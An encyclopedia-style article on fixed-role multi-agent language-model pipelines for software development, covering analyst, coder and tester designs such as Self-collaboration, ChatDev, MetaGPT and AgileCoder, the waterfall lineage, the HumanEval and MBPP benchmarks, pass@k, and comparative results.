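# Multi-agent software development with fixed roles: analysis, coding and testing pipelines and their limits

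## Language models, agents and the stages of software work

In multi-agent software development with fixed roles, several copies of a language model work as a team to develop a program, each with a set role. A typical team has an analyst that plans, a coder that writes the program and a tester that checks it. Such a system is a fixed-role pipeline because its designers choose the roles and their order before they know what program a user will ask for. The best-known early pipelines date from 2023 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Their division of labour comes from the stages into which engineers have split large software projects since at least 1970.

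### Language model calls and the context window

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. In a single use, or call, software sends the model a text called the prompt. The model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. The added text is the answer. The model retains nothing from the call, so if a second request builds on the first, the software must send the earlier prompt and answer again with the new request. The prompt therefore grows as a conversation continues.

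The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including both prompt and answer. In 2023 it was small enough to shape the design of these systems. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, capped each answer at 512 tokens and still could not test more than four rounds of exchange between roles because of the model's token limit. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, could not keep a full record of their agents' messages, and carried only the finished result of each phase into the next. The limit was a bigger problem for work on existing software, since a codebase can already contain many thousands of lines. A survey by Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering*, listed limited context length among the main obstacles to using language models on large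 codebases.

Splitting a job among several prompts was therefore attractive because each prompt had to contain only its own share of the material. Context windows have since grown many times over, which weakens this reason for dividing the work.

### What makes a model an agent

A language model on its own only returns text, whereas an agent is a language model run in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model its instructions and history, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies (such as running a file or messaging another agent), adds the outcome to the history and calls the model again. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024), a review of 71 studies, lists the parts of such an agent as the model itself, an objective, a memory of past states and feedback, perception of its surroundings, a range of actions, and a "rethink"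 step that evaluates the last result before the next action. Jin and colleagues see tools as the main difference, since tools let an agent run and debug code that a model alone could only write.

The papers of 2023 used the word "agent" more loosely. The three agents of Dong and colleagues were GPT-3.5 conversations without any tools. They differed in their role instructions, the opening prompts that tell each agent which team member it is and what it must deliver. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also describes three agents, but one is a Python script that runs tests and contains no language model. A "team of agents" can thus mean anything from one model under several prompts to a mixture of models and ordinary software, and a comparison between a team and a single agent depends a good deal on what the team consists of.

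### The waterfall model and the people in it

The roles come from human practice. Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* drew on years of work on spacecraft software to describe how a large program is built. A small program that its builders will run themselves needs only analysis and coding. For a large one that goes to a customer, Royce drew seven stages in order: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Each stage works from what the previous one delivered. The diagram of descending steps resembles a waterfall, which gave the "waterfall model" its name, although Royce never used the term. Saravanos (2025), in *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model*, credits a 1976 paper by Bell and Thayer with popularising it. Later versions usually have about five stages, and the ones that matter for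 language model teams are requirements, design, coding and testing.

In a human team, an analyst talks to the people who want the software and writes down what it must do, in enough detail for others to build from. In companies that sell software, a product manager often does much of this work, and *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) starts from the product manager's requirements document. An architect decides which parts the program has, what data they share and how they connect. Programmers write the code within that structure and check their own pieces. Testers run the assembled program against the requirements and report what fails. In small teams one person may do several of these jobs.

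At each handoff between stages, one role's output becomes the next role's material. Royce wanted handoffs in writing because a spoken record was "too intangible" for designers to build on. He also wanted test specialists who had not necessarily worked on the design, and a second person to read all code for slips such as a dropped minus sign. Language model systems reuse both ideas, with documents that pass between agents and a tester role.

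But Royce warned that the bare sequence is "risky and invites failure", because no one sees how the real program behaves until testing, near the end. Problems found then can force a redesign that sends the project back to its beginning, with an overrun of up to 100 percent. Royce advised building a new kind of program twice, the first time as a pilot, and involving the customer throughout. According to Saravanos, early industrial users often ignored this advice and adopted the most linear version, which critics from the 1990s onwards blamed for many failed projects. In a 2020 survey by the Project Management Institute, a professional body, 56 percent of organisations still used traditional approaches, including the waterfall model.

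Designers of language model teams mostly borrowed the waterfall sequence and added some feedback. Dong and colleagues cut it to analysis, coding and testing, with work returning to the coder when the tester finds a problem. As late as November 2025, *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* used requirements, design, implementation and testing as its agents' four activities. The sequence suits the tasks on which researchers usually tried these systems better than its reputation suggests. The standard advice is to use a waterfall process only when the requirements are well understood and unlikely to change much, and a benchmark problem has one fixed requirement and no customer who might change it. But a fixed requirement also removes the hardest part of a human analyst's job, which is finding out what people want.

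### Unit tests, HumanEval and MBPP

A unit test is a few lines of code that run one small piece of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. For a function that should add one to every number in a list, a test might pass in [1, 2, 3] and check that the result is [2, 3, 4]. The test fails if the function returns anything else or crashes.

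Researchers grade generated code this way because the older method, comparing its text with a reference solution, can be badly misleading. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using bubble sort, a textbook method of sorting a list. A copy of the reference solution with one comparison sign replaced by an equals sign did not run, yet it scored 0.961 out of 1 on BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap. A correct program with different variable names and a slightly different structure scored 0.204.

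HumanEval, the test set that appears most often in the early work on role-based teams, comes from OpenAI. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 Python problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because their model Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the function's name and inputs and a description in words, and comes with a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. Some resemble simple job interview questions. The paper includes three sample problems, each of which can be solved in a few lines. The largest Codex model succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts at adding one to each element of a list, 17 percent at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 percent at undoing a function that rotates the letters of a text in groups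 of three.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is Google's counterpart. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 small problems from crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. Each has a short description, usually one sentence, along with a solution and three tests. The solutions average 6.8 lines. Some descriptions were vague, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle, so the researchers edited and pruned part of the collection by hand. They reported 426 problems in this checked version, though later papers, including *ClarifyGPT* (2023), count 427. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the same model's success rate rose from 63 to 79 percent after the editing, so a fair share of the original failures came from how the problems were posed.

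A wrong program can pass three tests, or even eight. In *CodeScore*, Dong and colleagues therefore generated many more inputs of the same type as the existing ones and ran the reference solution on them to get the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 3 to 102 for MBPP and from 8 to 108 for HumanEval. Most papers call the extended sets MBPP-ET and HumanEval-ET, and scores on them are much lower. In *Self-collaboration*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone scored 67.6 percent on HumanEval but 50.6 percent on HumanEval-ET, and 68.3 percent on MBPP but 52.2 percent on MBPP-ET. Roughly a quarter of the programs that passed the original tests failed at least one of the new ones. Some of these failures may be disputable, because the expected outputs come from the reference solution even for odd inputs that the problem description never mentions.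 All four sets were still in use at the end of 2025, when *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* reported results on them.

### The pass@k measure

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The usual score allows for this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

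pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs out of the n contains only wrong ones, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs and c = 3 are correct. For k = 1, the fraction of selections with no correct program is C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.3, the share of correct programs. For k = 5, the fraction is C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 21/252, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 0.83 here, is biased. In their experiments, they generated 200 programs per problem to get steady estimates.

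Work on role-based teams nearly always reports pass@1. Dong, Jiang and colleagues switched off the random choice of tokens and submitted one program per problem, so their pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved. Because the "1" counts only submissions, a team may write, criticise and rewrite a program several times before submitting it and still have made only one attempt by this measure.

### Why a team of prompts might beat one

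The Codex results suggested that generating more programs per problem could help. One attempt per problem solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval, while 100 attempts produced at least one correct program for 70.2 percent of the problems. The model could often write a correct program, but developers still needed a way to identify it. A version of Codex trained further on self-contained functions solved 44.5 percent of the problems when the choice among 100 programs was based on the model's own confidence, and 77.5 percent when it was based on the benchmark's tests. A working system does not have those tests, so another good way to check programs seemed valuable.

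Dong, Jiang and colleagues gave three reasons, all drawn from human teamwork, to expect more from a team. First, breaking a complex task into subtasks makes each step easier to get right and to control. Second, members who review and test the code catch errors that its writer missed. Third, considering a request from several viewpoints makes the finished program less likely to reflect a misunderstanding of it. Qian and colleagues relied mainly on the first reason, because turning a written request into working software in a single step was still very hard for the models of the time. Huang and colleagues made the second reason more specific. They argued that when a model writes tests right after the code and in the same conversation, the code biases the tests, so a separate agent that has not seen the code should write them.

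The analogy with human teams is weak because people on a team differ in training and experience, whereas the analyst, coder and tester in these systems are usually the same model under different instructions. If the model misreads a requirement as coder, it may well misread it in the same way as tester. There was also reason to doubt that a model could find errors just by reading code. In 2021, Austin and colleagues found that even their best models generally could not predict a program's output for a given input. The models of 2023 were stronger, but researchers still had to show that prompting the same model again provided an independent check.

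Four systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Self-collaboration (April 2023) had an analyst, a coder and a tester. In ChatDev (July 2023), pairs of agents worked through design, coding and testing by conversation, while in MetaGPT (August 2023), agents in five company roles passed structured documents to each other. AgentCoder (December 2023) returned to three roles: a programmer, a test designer and a script that runs the tests.

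## The analyst, coder and tester pipeline step by step

Self-collaboration, from Peking University, has the simplest design of the four. Dong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for all three jobs and gave each copy its own role instruction. The rest of the system only passes text between the agents and determines when to stop. They had considered training a separate model for each job and then training the models to work together, but this would have been expensive, and little suitable training data existed.

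### Stages, roles and role instructions

The designers first split the task into stages and assign a type of role to each. The stages run in order, except that stages that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. Several agents of the same type can also share a stage and work in parallel. For example, once an analyst has settled how a website's pages, server program and database will connect, three coders could write them at the same time. The team in the experiments had only one analyst, one coder and one tester.

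A role instruction has three parts: a description of the team, a description of the role and its duties, and the user's requirement. Each agent receives its instruction once, at the start of its conversation.

The analyst breaks the requirement into easy subproblems and writes a high-level plan, leaving the implementation to the coder. The coder writes Python code that follows the plan, then repairs it when a test report arrives, taking care not to introduce new bugs. The tester checks whether the code satisfies the requirement and briefly lists any problems, or writes "Code Test Passed" if there are none. The fixed phrase makes approval easy for the surrounding program to detect.

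Dong and colleagues changed their advice on how to word such instructions. In the first version of their paper, from April 2023, they wrote that a more detailed task description generally brings the model's behaviour closer to what the user expects. In the later version, they recommend a clear, concise description.

### The shared blackboard

The agents exchange their work through a shared blackboard. The term comes from much older AI research, where it meant a common store in which separate programs post partial results for each other to use. Here the store holds ordinary text: the analyst's plan, the coder's programs and the tester's reports. Dong and colleagues describe each agent's turn with the formula

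s_t = argmax P(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1), R_t, x)

where x is the user's requirement, R_t is the role responsible for stage t, s_1 to s_(t−1) are the outputs of the earlier stages, and s_t is the new output. P is the probability that the language model gives to a text after reading everything to the right of the bar, and "argmax" selects the text with the highest probability. In practice the model picks the most likely token at each step, which only approximates the most likely complete text.

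The formula specifies what goes into the prompt. The coder starts with the requirement, its role instruction and the analyst's plan, and when it acts again it also has the tester's report. If one model planned, coded and reviewed its own code in a single conversation, each step would be conditioned on the requirement and the earlier text in much the same way. Only the role term R_t would be missing, so the formula by itself gives little reason to expect a large gain from a team.

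A second formula keeps track of the program that the system will eventually submit:

y_t = f(s_t, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the program after stage t, and f is a rule for updating it. In the three-role team, only the coder can edit the program. The analyst and the tester can influence it only through what they write.

### The algorithm

A complete run goes as follows.

1. The system starts the three agents with their role instructions and sets up an empty blackboard.
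2. The analyst reads the requirement and posts a list of subtasks and a plan.
3. The coder reads the requirement and the plan, and posts a program.
4. The tester reads the program and posts a report.
5. If the report finds no problems, the run ends and the system submits the program.
6. If the report lists problems, the coder posts a revised program and the run goes back to step 4.
7. If the agents reach the limit of four interactions first, the system submits the coder's latest program, whether or not the tester has approved it.

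In the general description of the framework, every stage gives feedback to the one before it. In the three-role team, however, the coder's listed duties do not include questioning the plan, and the analyst's do not include revising it. A misreading by the analyst can therefore survive all four interactions unless the tester notices that the code departs from the requirement. More interactions helped somewhat in the researchers' tests, but most of the gain came from the first one.

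### A worked case

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with a HumanEval problem about processing a list. The analyst splits the requirement into subtasks and turns them into a plan. The coder's program follows the plan closely, with nearly every function and step matching an item in it. But it also contains this line:

`lst = list(set(lst))`

The line converts the list to a Python set, which cannot contain duplicates, and back again, so [3, 3, 1] would lose one of its 3s. In its report, the tester points this out, warns that the program could fail on some inputs, and recommends deleting the line. The coder deletes it. The tester then reads the revised program and reports that no problems remain and that all tests pass, and the run ends.

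The tester in this system is a language model that reads the code and writes the kind of report that testing might produce, without running any tests. It cannot execute a program, so "all tests pass" is a prediction about what the program would do. Dong and colleagues chose this design to avoid the extra work of supplying test cases and a compiler. They also tried giving the tester real execution results, and the scores were about the same.

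In the worked case, reading the code was enough to find the error. Anyone who knows Python knows that `set` removes duplicates, and a model trained on a lot of Python code is likely to notice this too. Other errors appear only when someone works through a program with particular values, which the Google models of 2021 generally could not do.

The four sample test reports in the paper's appendix show how convincing a mistaken report can look. The researchers used them as examples for the model in a control experiment without roles, and it is unclear whether a person or a model wrote them. One concerns a function that should sort the values in the even positions of a list and leave the rest alone. The program does this correctly, but according to the report it should sort the even numbers instead. Another report contains the false claim that a function for recognising prime numbers returns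 "true" for 1, although its first lines return "false" for 1 and everything below it. The same report also identifies a real bug in the main function, which returns the wrong element of its list. Both complaints are written in the same confident tone, so a coder that receives such a report must rely on its own reading of the code to tell which is true.

### Results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

For their main comparison, Dong and colleagues gave the model a description of each function, its name and inputs, and some examples of its use. They ran the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 both as a single agent and as a team. They also used two harder benchmarks, APPS and CoderEval. APPS contains problems from programming websites, with descriptions that average 293 words, and the researchers used problems from its "interview" and "competition" levels. The functions in CoderEval may depend on other code,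 as functions in real projects usually do. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Benchmark | Single GPT-3.5 agent | Three-role team |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval-ET | 42.7 | 56.1 |
| MBPP | 52.2 | 68.2 |
| MBPP-ET | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| APPS, interview level | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| APPS, competition level | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| CoderEval, average | 19.82 | 29.14 |

The team solved 17 percentage points more of HumanEval and 16 more of MBPP than the single agent. These gains on short functions were large for 2023, though the model was weak by later standards. They persisted on the extended test sets, so they do not come only from incorrect programs that passed because there were too few tests. The MBPP result is less certain because the researchers suspected that GPT-3.5 had seen part of the benchmark during training.

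The paper often reports relative improvements, which can make small changes look large. On competition problems, for example, the relative gain is 183 percent, but the team still failed more than 96 percent of them.

CoderEval also groups its functions by what they depend on, and the team's advantage varied by group. The score rose from 35.87 to 47.63 percent for standalone functions and from 21.43 to 38.1 percent for functions that use a public library, but only from 9.57 to 13.04 percent for functions that depend on code elsewhere in the same project. A likely reason is that the three agents have the same information and can't open the project's other files, so if the coder lacks the definition of a function it must call, the analyst and tester can't supply it.

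A single model could get part of the gain with better prompting. Self-planning, a method from some of the same researchers, has one model write a plan before it writes the code. It scored 65.2 percent on HumanEval, nearly half of the full team's gain over the plain prompt. Self-debugging, in which one model explains and corrects its own code, scored 61.6 percent on HumanEval but 52.3 percent on MBPP-ET, higher than the team's 49.5 percent.

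In the first version of their paper, Dong and colleagues claimed that a team of GPT-3.5 agents could outperform GPT-4. At that point they had only one GPT-4 score, 67.0 percent on HumanEval, taken from OpenAI's report. When they later ran GPT-4 themselves, the GPT-3.5 team still scored higher on HumanEval and HumanEval-ET but only about the same on MBPP. The claim no longer appears in the later abstract.

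A team of GPT-4 agents did better still, scoring 90.2 percent on HumanEval and 78.9 percent on MBPP, compared with 67.7 and 68.1 percent for GPT-4 alone. On HumanEval, the team structure removed about 40 percent of GPT-3.5's failures and about 70 percent of GPT-4's, so the stronger model benefited more. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller open models, where collaboration began to help at around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and generally helped more as models grew. Versions of Meta's CodeLlama trained to follow instructions usually gained more than the originals, which makes sense because the method consists almost entirely of instructions.

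### Which role causes the errors

To find out where the team still failed, Dong and colleagues sorted the 164 HumanEval problems into those the coder could solve alone, those only the team solved, and those the team failed too. The second group made up 18.4 percent, or about 30 problems. This matches the team's gain in a harder version of the experiment, where the agents saw only the description of each function and the score rose from 45.1 to 63.5 percent. The team still failed about 60 problems. The researchers read through the failures and decided which role was responsible for each.

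The coder, which writes every line of the program, made most of the errors. The researchers link these errors to the ability of the underlying model. A plan and a review can help only if the model can write the code when told what to do.

The analyst's errors came mainly from ambiguous or incomplete requirements. Dong and colleagues do not attribute these errors entirely to the analyst, and suggest clearer requirements or a little human guidance. With no customer to ask, the analyst has to choose an interpretation, which the coder then receives as part of the plan.

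The tester's errors mostly involved exception handling, the code that deals with unexpected input. A tester might recommend that a function stop with an error message when it receives an empty list. This is often sensible engineering, but the program fails if the benchmark requires the function to return a value for an empty list. The researchers had evidently anticipated the problem, because the tester's instructions end with "Do not include any error handling or exception handling suggestions". Such suggestions were still its main source of failures, so a role instruction evidently makes some behaviour less likely without ruling it out.

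The three groups do not include problems that the coder solved alone but the team then got wrong. The closest figure in the paper is an estimate that the analyst and tester caused the program to deviate from the requirement in less than 1 percent of cases. That is reassuringly low, but it does not directly measure how many correct programs became wrong after a mistaken report.

### Demonstrations on larger programs

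Short functions are an odd test for a method justified by the difficulty of complex software, so Dong and colleagues added two larger examples with GPT-4 in all three roles. In the first, the agents wrote a game in which the player uses the mouse to steer a character past obstacles and falling bombs. The game worked without human help, and bombs that reached the bottom of the screen reappeared at the top, although the request had not mentioned this. When asked directly, the model produced only a rough draft, and repeated prompts to add functionality did not complete it. In the second example, the agents built a weather website with a search function and a temperature map, while direct generation tended to leave out some of the requested information.

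Both examples are single demonstrations. The researchers judged the results themselves and reported no success rate over many games or websites. The examples show that the team could produce such a program at least once, which was impressive in 2023, but not how often it would succeed.

Luan, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Robotic Development through Collaborative Framework by Large Language Models*, gave the same three roles to ChatGPT agents and had them program a four-legged robot to follow a person. The tester had better information here, because someone watched the real robot and described what it did. When told that the robot responded slowly and kept losing its target, the tester proposed new values for the steering and speed settings. If several adjustments failed, the complaint went back to the analyst, which does not happen in the Peking team's worked case. Luan and colleagues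 conclude that a single model could not have done the task, but they report one successful demonstration and no measured comparison with a single model.

### Later tests of the same team

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, measured how well Self-collaboration builds web applications. They took 46 small applications from GitHub, wrote 244 requirements for them, and prepared 703 tests that operate the finished application in a browser as a user would. For example, when the user clicks a key on a virtual piano, the application must play the right sound and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The researchers replaced Self-collaboration's Python developer role with a web developer, then compared the pipeline with a plain request to the same model. They did this with each of six models, all newer than GPT-3.5.

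The large gains of 2023 did not reappear. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the team met 49.0 percent of the requirements and the plain request met 48.7 percent. With GPT-4o, the figures were 46.8 and 46.0 percent. The team did clearly worse than the plain request with GPT-4o-mini (37.9 against 44.8 percent) and clearly better with a Qwen model of about 70 billion parameters (42.6 against 35.8 percent). The 2023 pattern, in which stronger models gained more, did not hold either. Both the models and the tasks had changed since then, so the study cannot show which change reduced the benefit. Newer models may already do much of the analyst's planning on their own, and a tester that only reads code may be less useful when errors appear after a click in the browser.

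Four experts also inspected a sample of the applications. Among the systems compared, Self-collaboration had the most errors of detail, where a feature mostly worked but missed something small, and the plain request had the fewest. Liu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to details getting lost as a requirement passes through several agents, each of which concentrates on the main functions. This is a little surprising for Self-collaboration, because its formula includes the original requirement at every stage, but the model may still give some details too little weight, especially when a shorter plan follows the requirement in the prompt.

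Dong and Jiang later returned to the design with a larger group. *OpenCollab* (Hsu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-collaboration as the first multi-agent collaboration system for coding, and the accompanying software, also called OpenCollab, still starts an analyst, a coder and a tester by default. The agents now have tools and work on existing projects. On 36 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real codebases, a team with these three roles solved 63.9 percent and a single agent with the same model solved 69.4 percent, a difference of two tasks. Running the single agent a second time changed the outcome on five of the 36 tasks, so the test gives no sign of a benefit from the team but is too small to establish that it does harm.

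## How simulated software companies pass work between roles

Self-collaboration has three roles and one shared store of text, so it needs few rules for passing work on. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate whole companies and have more handoffs, which ChatDev manages through conversation and MetaGPT through documents.

### Dialogue in ChatDev

Qian and colleagues divide the work into design, coding and testing phases. Design is a single subtask. Coding is split into writing a first version and completing whatever it left unfinished. Testing is split into a code review, in which an agent reads the program, and a system test, which runs it. These five subtasks follow a fixed order, which the researchers call a chat chain. The agents have job titles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester.

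Every subtask is a conversation between two agents, an instructor that sets the direction and an assistant that proposes solutions in text or code. Two agents can reach agreement more simply than a larger group can, and nobody has to decide who speaks next. Once the two have settled on a solution, the assistant begins its reply with a fixed marker so that the surrounding program can detect the agreement. If the marker never appears, the subtask ends when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

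Two copies of a language model do not reliably keep up such a conversation on their own. They swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies. Qian and colleagues therefore use a technique from CAMEL, an earlier role-playing system. At the start of the subtask, each agent receives a long prompt that covers the goal, its role, the available tools, the message format, when to stop and what to avoid. The two prompts are nearly mirror images. The agents then converse without further outside prompting.

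Within a phase, the agents have the whole conversation so far, which the researchers call short-term memory. Between phases, only the agreed solutions survive. The first instruction of phase i+1 is

I₁^(i+1) = τ(M^1) ∪ … ∪ τ(M^i) ∪ P^(i+1)

where M^j is the full conversation of phase j, τ extracts the solution from it, and P^(i+1) is a prompt that the designers wrote in advance for the new phase. The solutions accumulate, so the tester still has the design from the first phase. But the arguments behind it are gone, along with any options that the agents considered and rejected. If the design agents chose a web page over a desktop program for some good reason, the programmer receives the choice without the reason. Qian and colleagues expected this rule not only to save space in the context window but also to keep each conversation on its own task.

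### Asking for details before answering

Models often produce plausible but wrong text, which researchers call hallucination. In code, this can mean a function with no body, a program that does not run, or one that does something other than what the user requested. Qian and colleagues noticed that such errors often followed a vague instruction. They call their remedy "communicative dehallucination". Before answering, the assistant briefly takes the instructor's role and asks for a missing detail, such as the exact name of an external library and the class that the program needs from it. The instructor replies, and the assistant then gives its solution. Each exchange deals with one detail, so a conversation may need several. ChatDev uses the method when agents complete, review and test code.

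Removing the questions lowered the share of programs without placeholder code from 56 to 47 percent, and the share that compiled and ran from 88 to 84 percent. A third score, which compares the meaning of the code with that of the request, barely changed (0.802 to 0.798). So the questions seem to help mainly by reducing unfinished code. This fits the code reviews, where unimplemented methods were the most common topic, at about 35 percent of the discussion.

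However, the instructor is another copy of the same model and has no contact with the user. It can supply the name of a library, because that is general knowledge, which the model may recall better when the question is narrow. If only the user could know the missing detail, the instructor has to make it up.

### Documents in MetaGPT

Hong and colleagues regard free conversation as the weak point of such systems. They compare it to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on, and they imagine a product manager and an architect chatting about lunch. MetaGPT instead follows standard operating procedures, a company's written rules for who delivers what and in which form.

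| Role | Works from | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document with goals, user stories, competing products and a list of requirements |
| Architect | The requirements document | A file list, data structures, interfaces and a diagram of how the parts call each other |
| Project manager | The design | A list of tasks, one for each code file |
| Engineer | The requirements, the design and a task | Code |
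| QA (quality assurance) engineer | The code | Unit tests and corrections |

A user story is one sentence, written from the user's point of view, that says what the user wants. An interface gives the name of a function or class with its inputs and outputs, so that the author of one file can use another file without reading it. Each role's prompt contains a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. Some roles also have tools. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code and revise it after an error.

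The agents publish these documents in a shared message pool instead of sending them directly to each other, and each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document but has little use for the QA engineer's reports. An agent starts work when everything it depends on has arrived in the pool. Self-collaboration's blackboard instead puts all earlier outputs into every prompt. Subscriptions keep prompts shorter, but the designers may leave out something a role turns out to need.

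Hong and colleagues say the documents contain all necessary information, but a format can only guarantee that every heading has something under it, and that content may be wrong or irrelevant. They also tried letting the agents learn from earlier projects. Before starting a new one, each agent reviews feedback on the documents it received in previous projects and rewrites its own constraints. The designers' document formats stay the same.

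### One request through the documents

The sample run in Hong and colleagues' appendix shows what each role hands over, but it seems to mix two projects. The user asks for a drawing program, and the diagrams, code and tests appear to belong to that program. The requirements document and file list instead describe a colour meter, a tool that reports the red, green and blue values of a colour.

The requirements document begins with the original request, in this case for a colour meter that outputs colour values "when it moves". The request leaves unclear what "it" is and where the colours come from. The product manager settles this in the user stories, one of which has the user select any colour on the screen. The document also lists three goals (ease of use, accuracy and immediate updates) and compares five existing colour pickers, which is a lot of market research for such a small tool.

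The architect then chooses the tools. Tkinter, Python's standard toolkit for windows and buttons, will draw the interface. A library called Pillow will read the pixel under the mouse pointer, and a separate thread will keep the values up to date. The file list contains `main.py`, `color_picker.py`, `gui.py` and `tests.py`. In the form's last field, which is for anything unclear, the architect writes that the requirement is clear. The ambiguity is gone only because the product manager picked one reading of the request.

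Two diagrams complete the design. One shows the classes with their data and functions, and the other shows the order in which the parts call each other. The project manager works out what each file is for and turns that into a task for an engineer.

The printed code file, `color_picker.py`, defines a class with a button that opens a standard colour dialog, and a function `get_color` that returns the chosen colour. A drawing program needs this to set its pen colour, but the colour meter would need code that reads the screen.

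The QA engineer's tests check that the colour starts as black and can change to white. A comment in the test file recommends moving the class to `color_picker.py`, where it already is. The class import is commented out, so the test file as printed would fail with an error if run by itself. In this one example, two roles had different ideas of the file layout, a mismatch the documents should prevent.

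### Test-driven, Scrum and agile versions

ChatDev and MetaGPT both follow the waterfall sequence, although many human teams now work in shorter cycles. In *SOEN-101*, Lin, Kim and Chen (2024) tested whether the choice of process matters for language models. Their system, FlowGen, uses GPT-3.5 for the roles of requirement engineer, architect, developer and tester, and arranges these roles in three ways.

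The waterfall version goes from requirements to design, code and tests, and the work returns to the developer if tests fail. In the test-driven version, the tester writes the tests before the developer writes the code. The Scrum version, named after a method in which teams work in short periods called sprints, adds a scrum master and a meeting at the start of each sprint. All the other roles read the problem and comment on it, and the scrum master turns the discussion into tasks for each role. In all three versions, the tester and the next role review each document, and its author then revises it.

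The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Process | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 64.4 | 49.8 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Waterfall | 69.5 | 59.4 | 76.3 | 51.1 |
| Test-driven | 69.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| Scrum | 75.2 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 56.7 |

Writing the tests first made almost no difference. The Scrum version scored about four to six points higher than the other two and was the only one to beat the plain model on all four benchmarks. The meetings explain only part of its lead, since without them it still scored 73.6 percent on HumanEval and 79.4 percent on MBPP, ahead of both other versions. The remaining differences are mostly in wording, such as "user story" in place of "requirement document", and it is unclear why they should matter.

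*AgileCoder*, by Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2024), combines two kinds of handoff, ChatDev's instructor-assistant pairs and MetaGPT's shared pool for results. A product manager writes a backlog, a list of tasks with conditions for accepting each one, and a scrum master comments on it. In each sprint, the agents take some of the tasks through planning, coding, testing and review. The product manager then compares the results with the backlog and decides whether to start another sprint.

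Another component of the system, which contains no language model, keeps a graph of which code files import which others and updates it after every change. If `user_manager.py` imports `user.py` and an agent edits `user_manager.py`, the tester has to recheck that file and any files that depend on it, but not `user.py`. When a program crashes, the graph also helps select the files that the developer needs in its prompt.

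With GPT-3.5, AgileCoder scored 70.5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 62.8 for MetaGPT and 61.8 for ChatDev. The researchers also had the systems write 14 larger programs and checked by hand how many requirements each program met. AgileCoder averaged 57.8 percent and ChatDev 32.8, though AgileCoder used about five times as many tokens. The sprints do not seem to be the main reason for the lead. Limiting the system to a single sprint lowered its score by only 1.0 points on HumanEval and 2.5 on MBPP, but the functions in those tests are too short to build in stages. On the larger programs, AgileCoder needed 1.64 sprints on average. Removing the file graph had a much larger effect on these programs, lowering the average to about 23 percent even among the tasks that still fitted in the context window.

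In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) compared three processes on whole programs with newer models. They used the MetaGPT framework to build 11 small games and tools with each combination of process and four models, 132 runs in total. The processes were waterfall, agile and the V-model, which pairs every development stage with a test stage, so that acceptance tests check the requirements and integration tests check the design. The agile version took a median of 450 seconds per project, against 118 for waterfall, and used about twice as many tokens. In manual tests, the median failure rate was 40 percent for agile, 90 percent for the V-model and 100 percent for waterfall.

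The statistical evidence for a difference in failure rates is weak (p = 0.041) despite how large these gaps look, and Ha and colleagues call agile's lead in quality tentative. Their waterfall version also has no step that returns failed tests to the developer, while FlowGen's does. Two systems with the same process name can therefore differ in the feature most likely to matter. Agile's advantage in this study may come mainly from being able to correct mistakes.

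### Processes written for each task

All these systems use one process for every request. In *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a language model instead reads the request and proposes a sequence of phases, such as design, coding and testing. ChatDev then carries out the sequence, and a compiler checks whether the resulting program builds. The researchers generated 1,000 sequences this way, of which 350 were distinct. Some included phases that do not exist, such as "UsernameSet", or put testing before coding.

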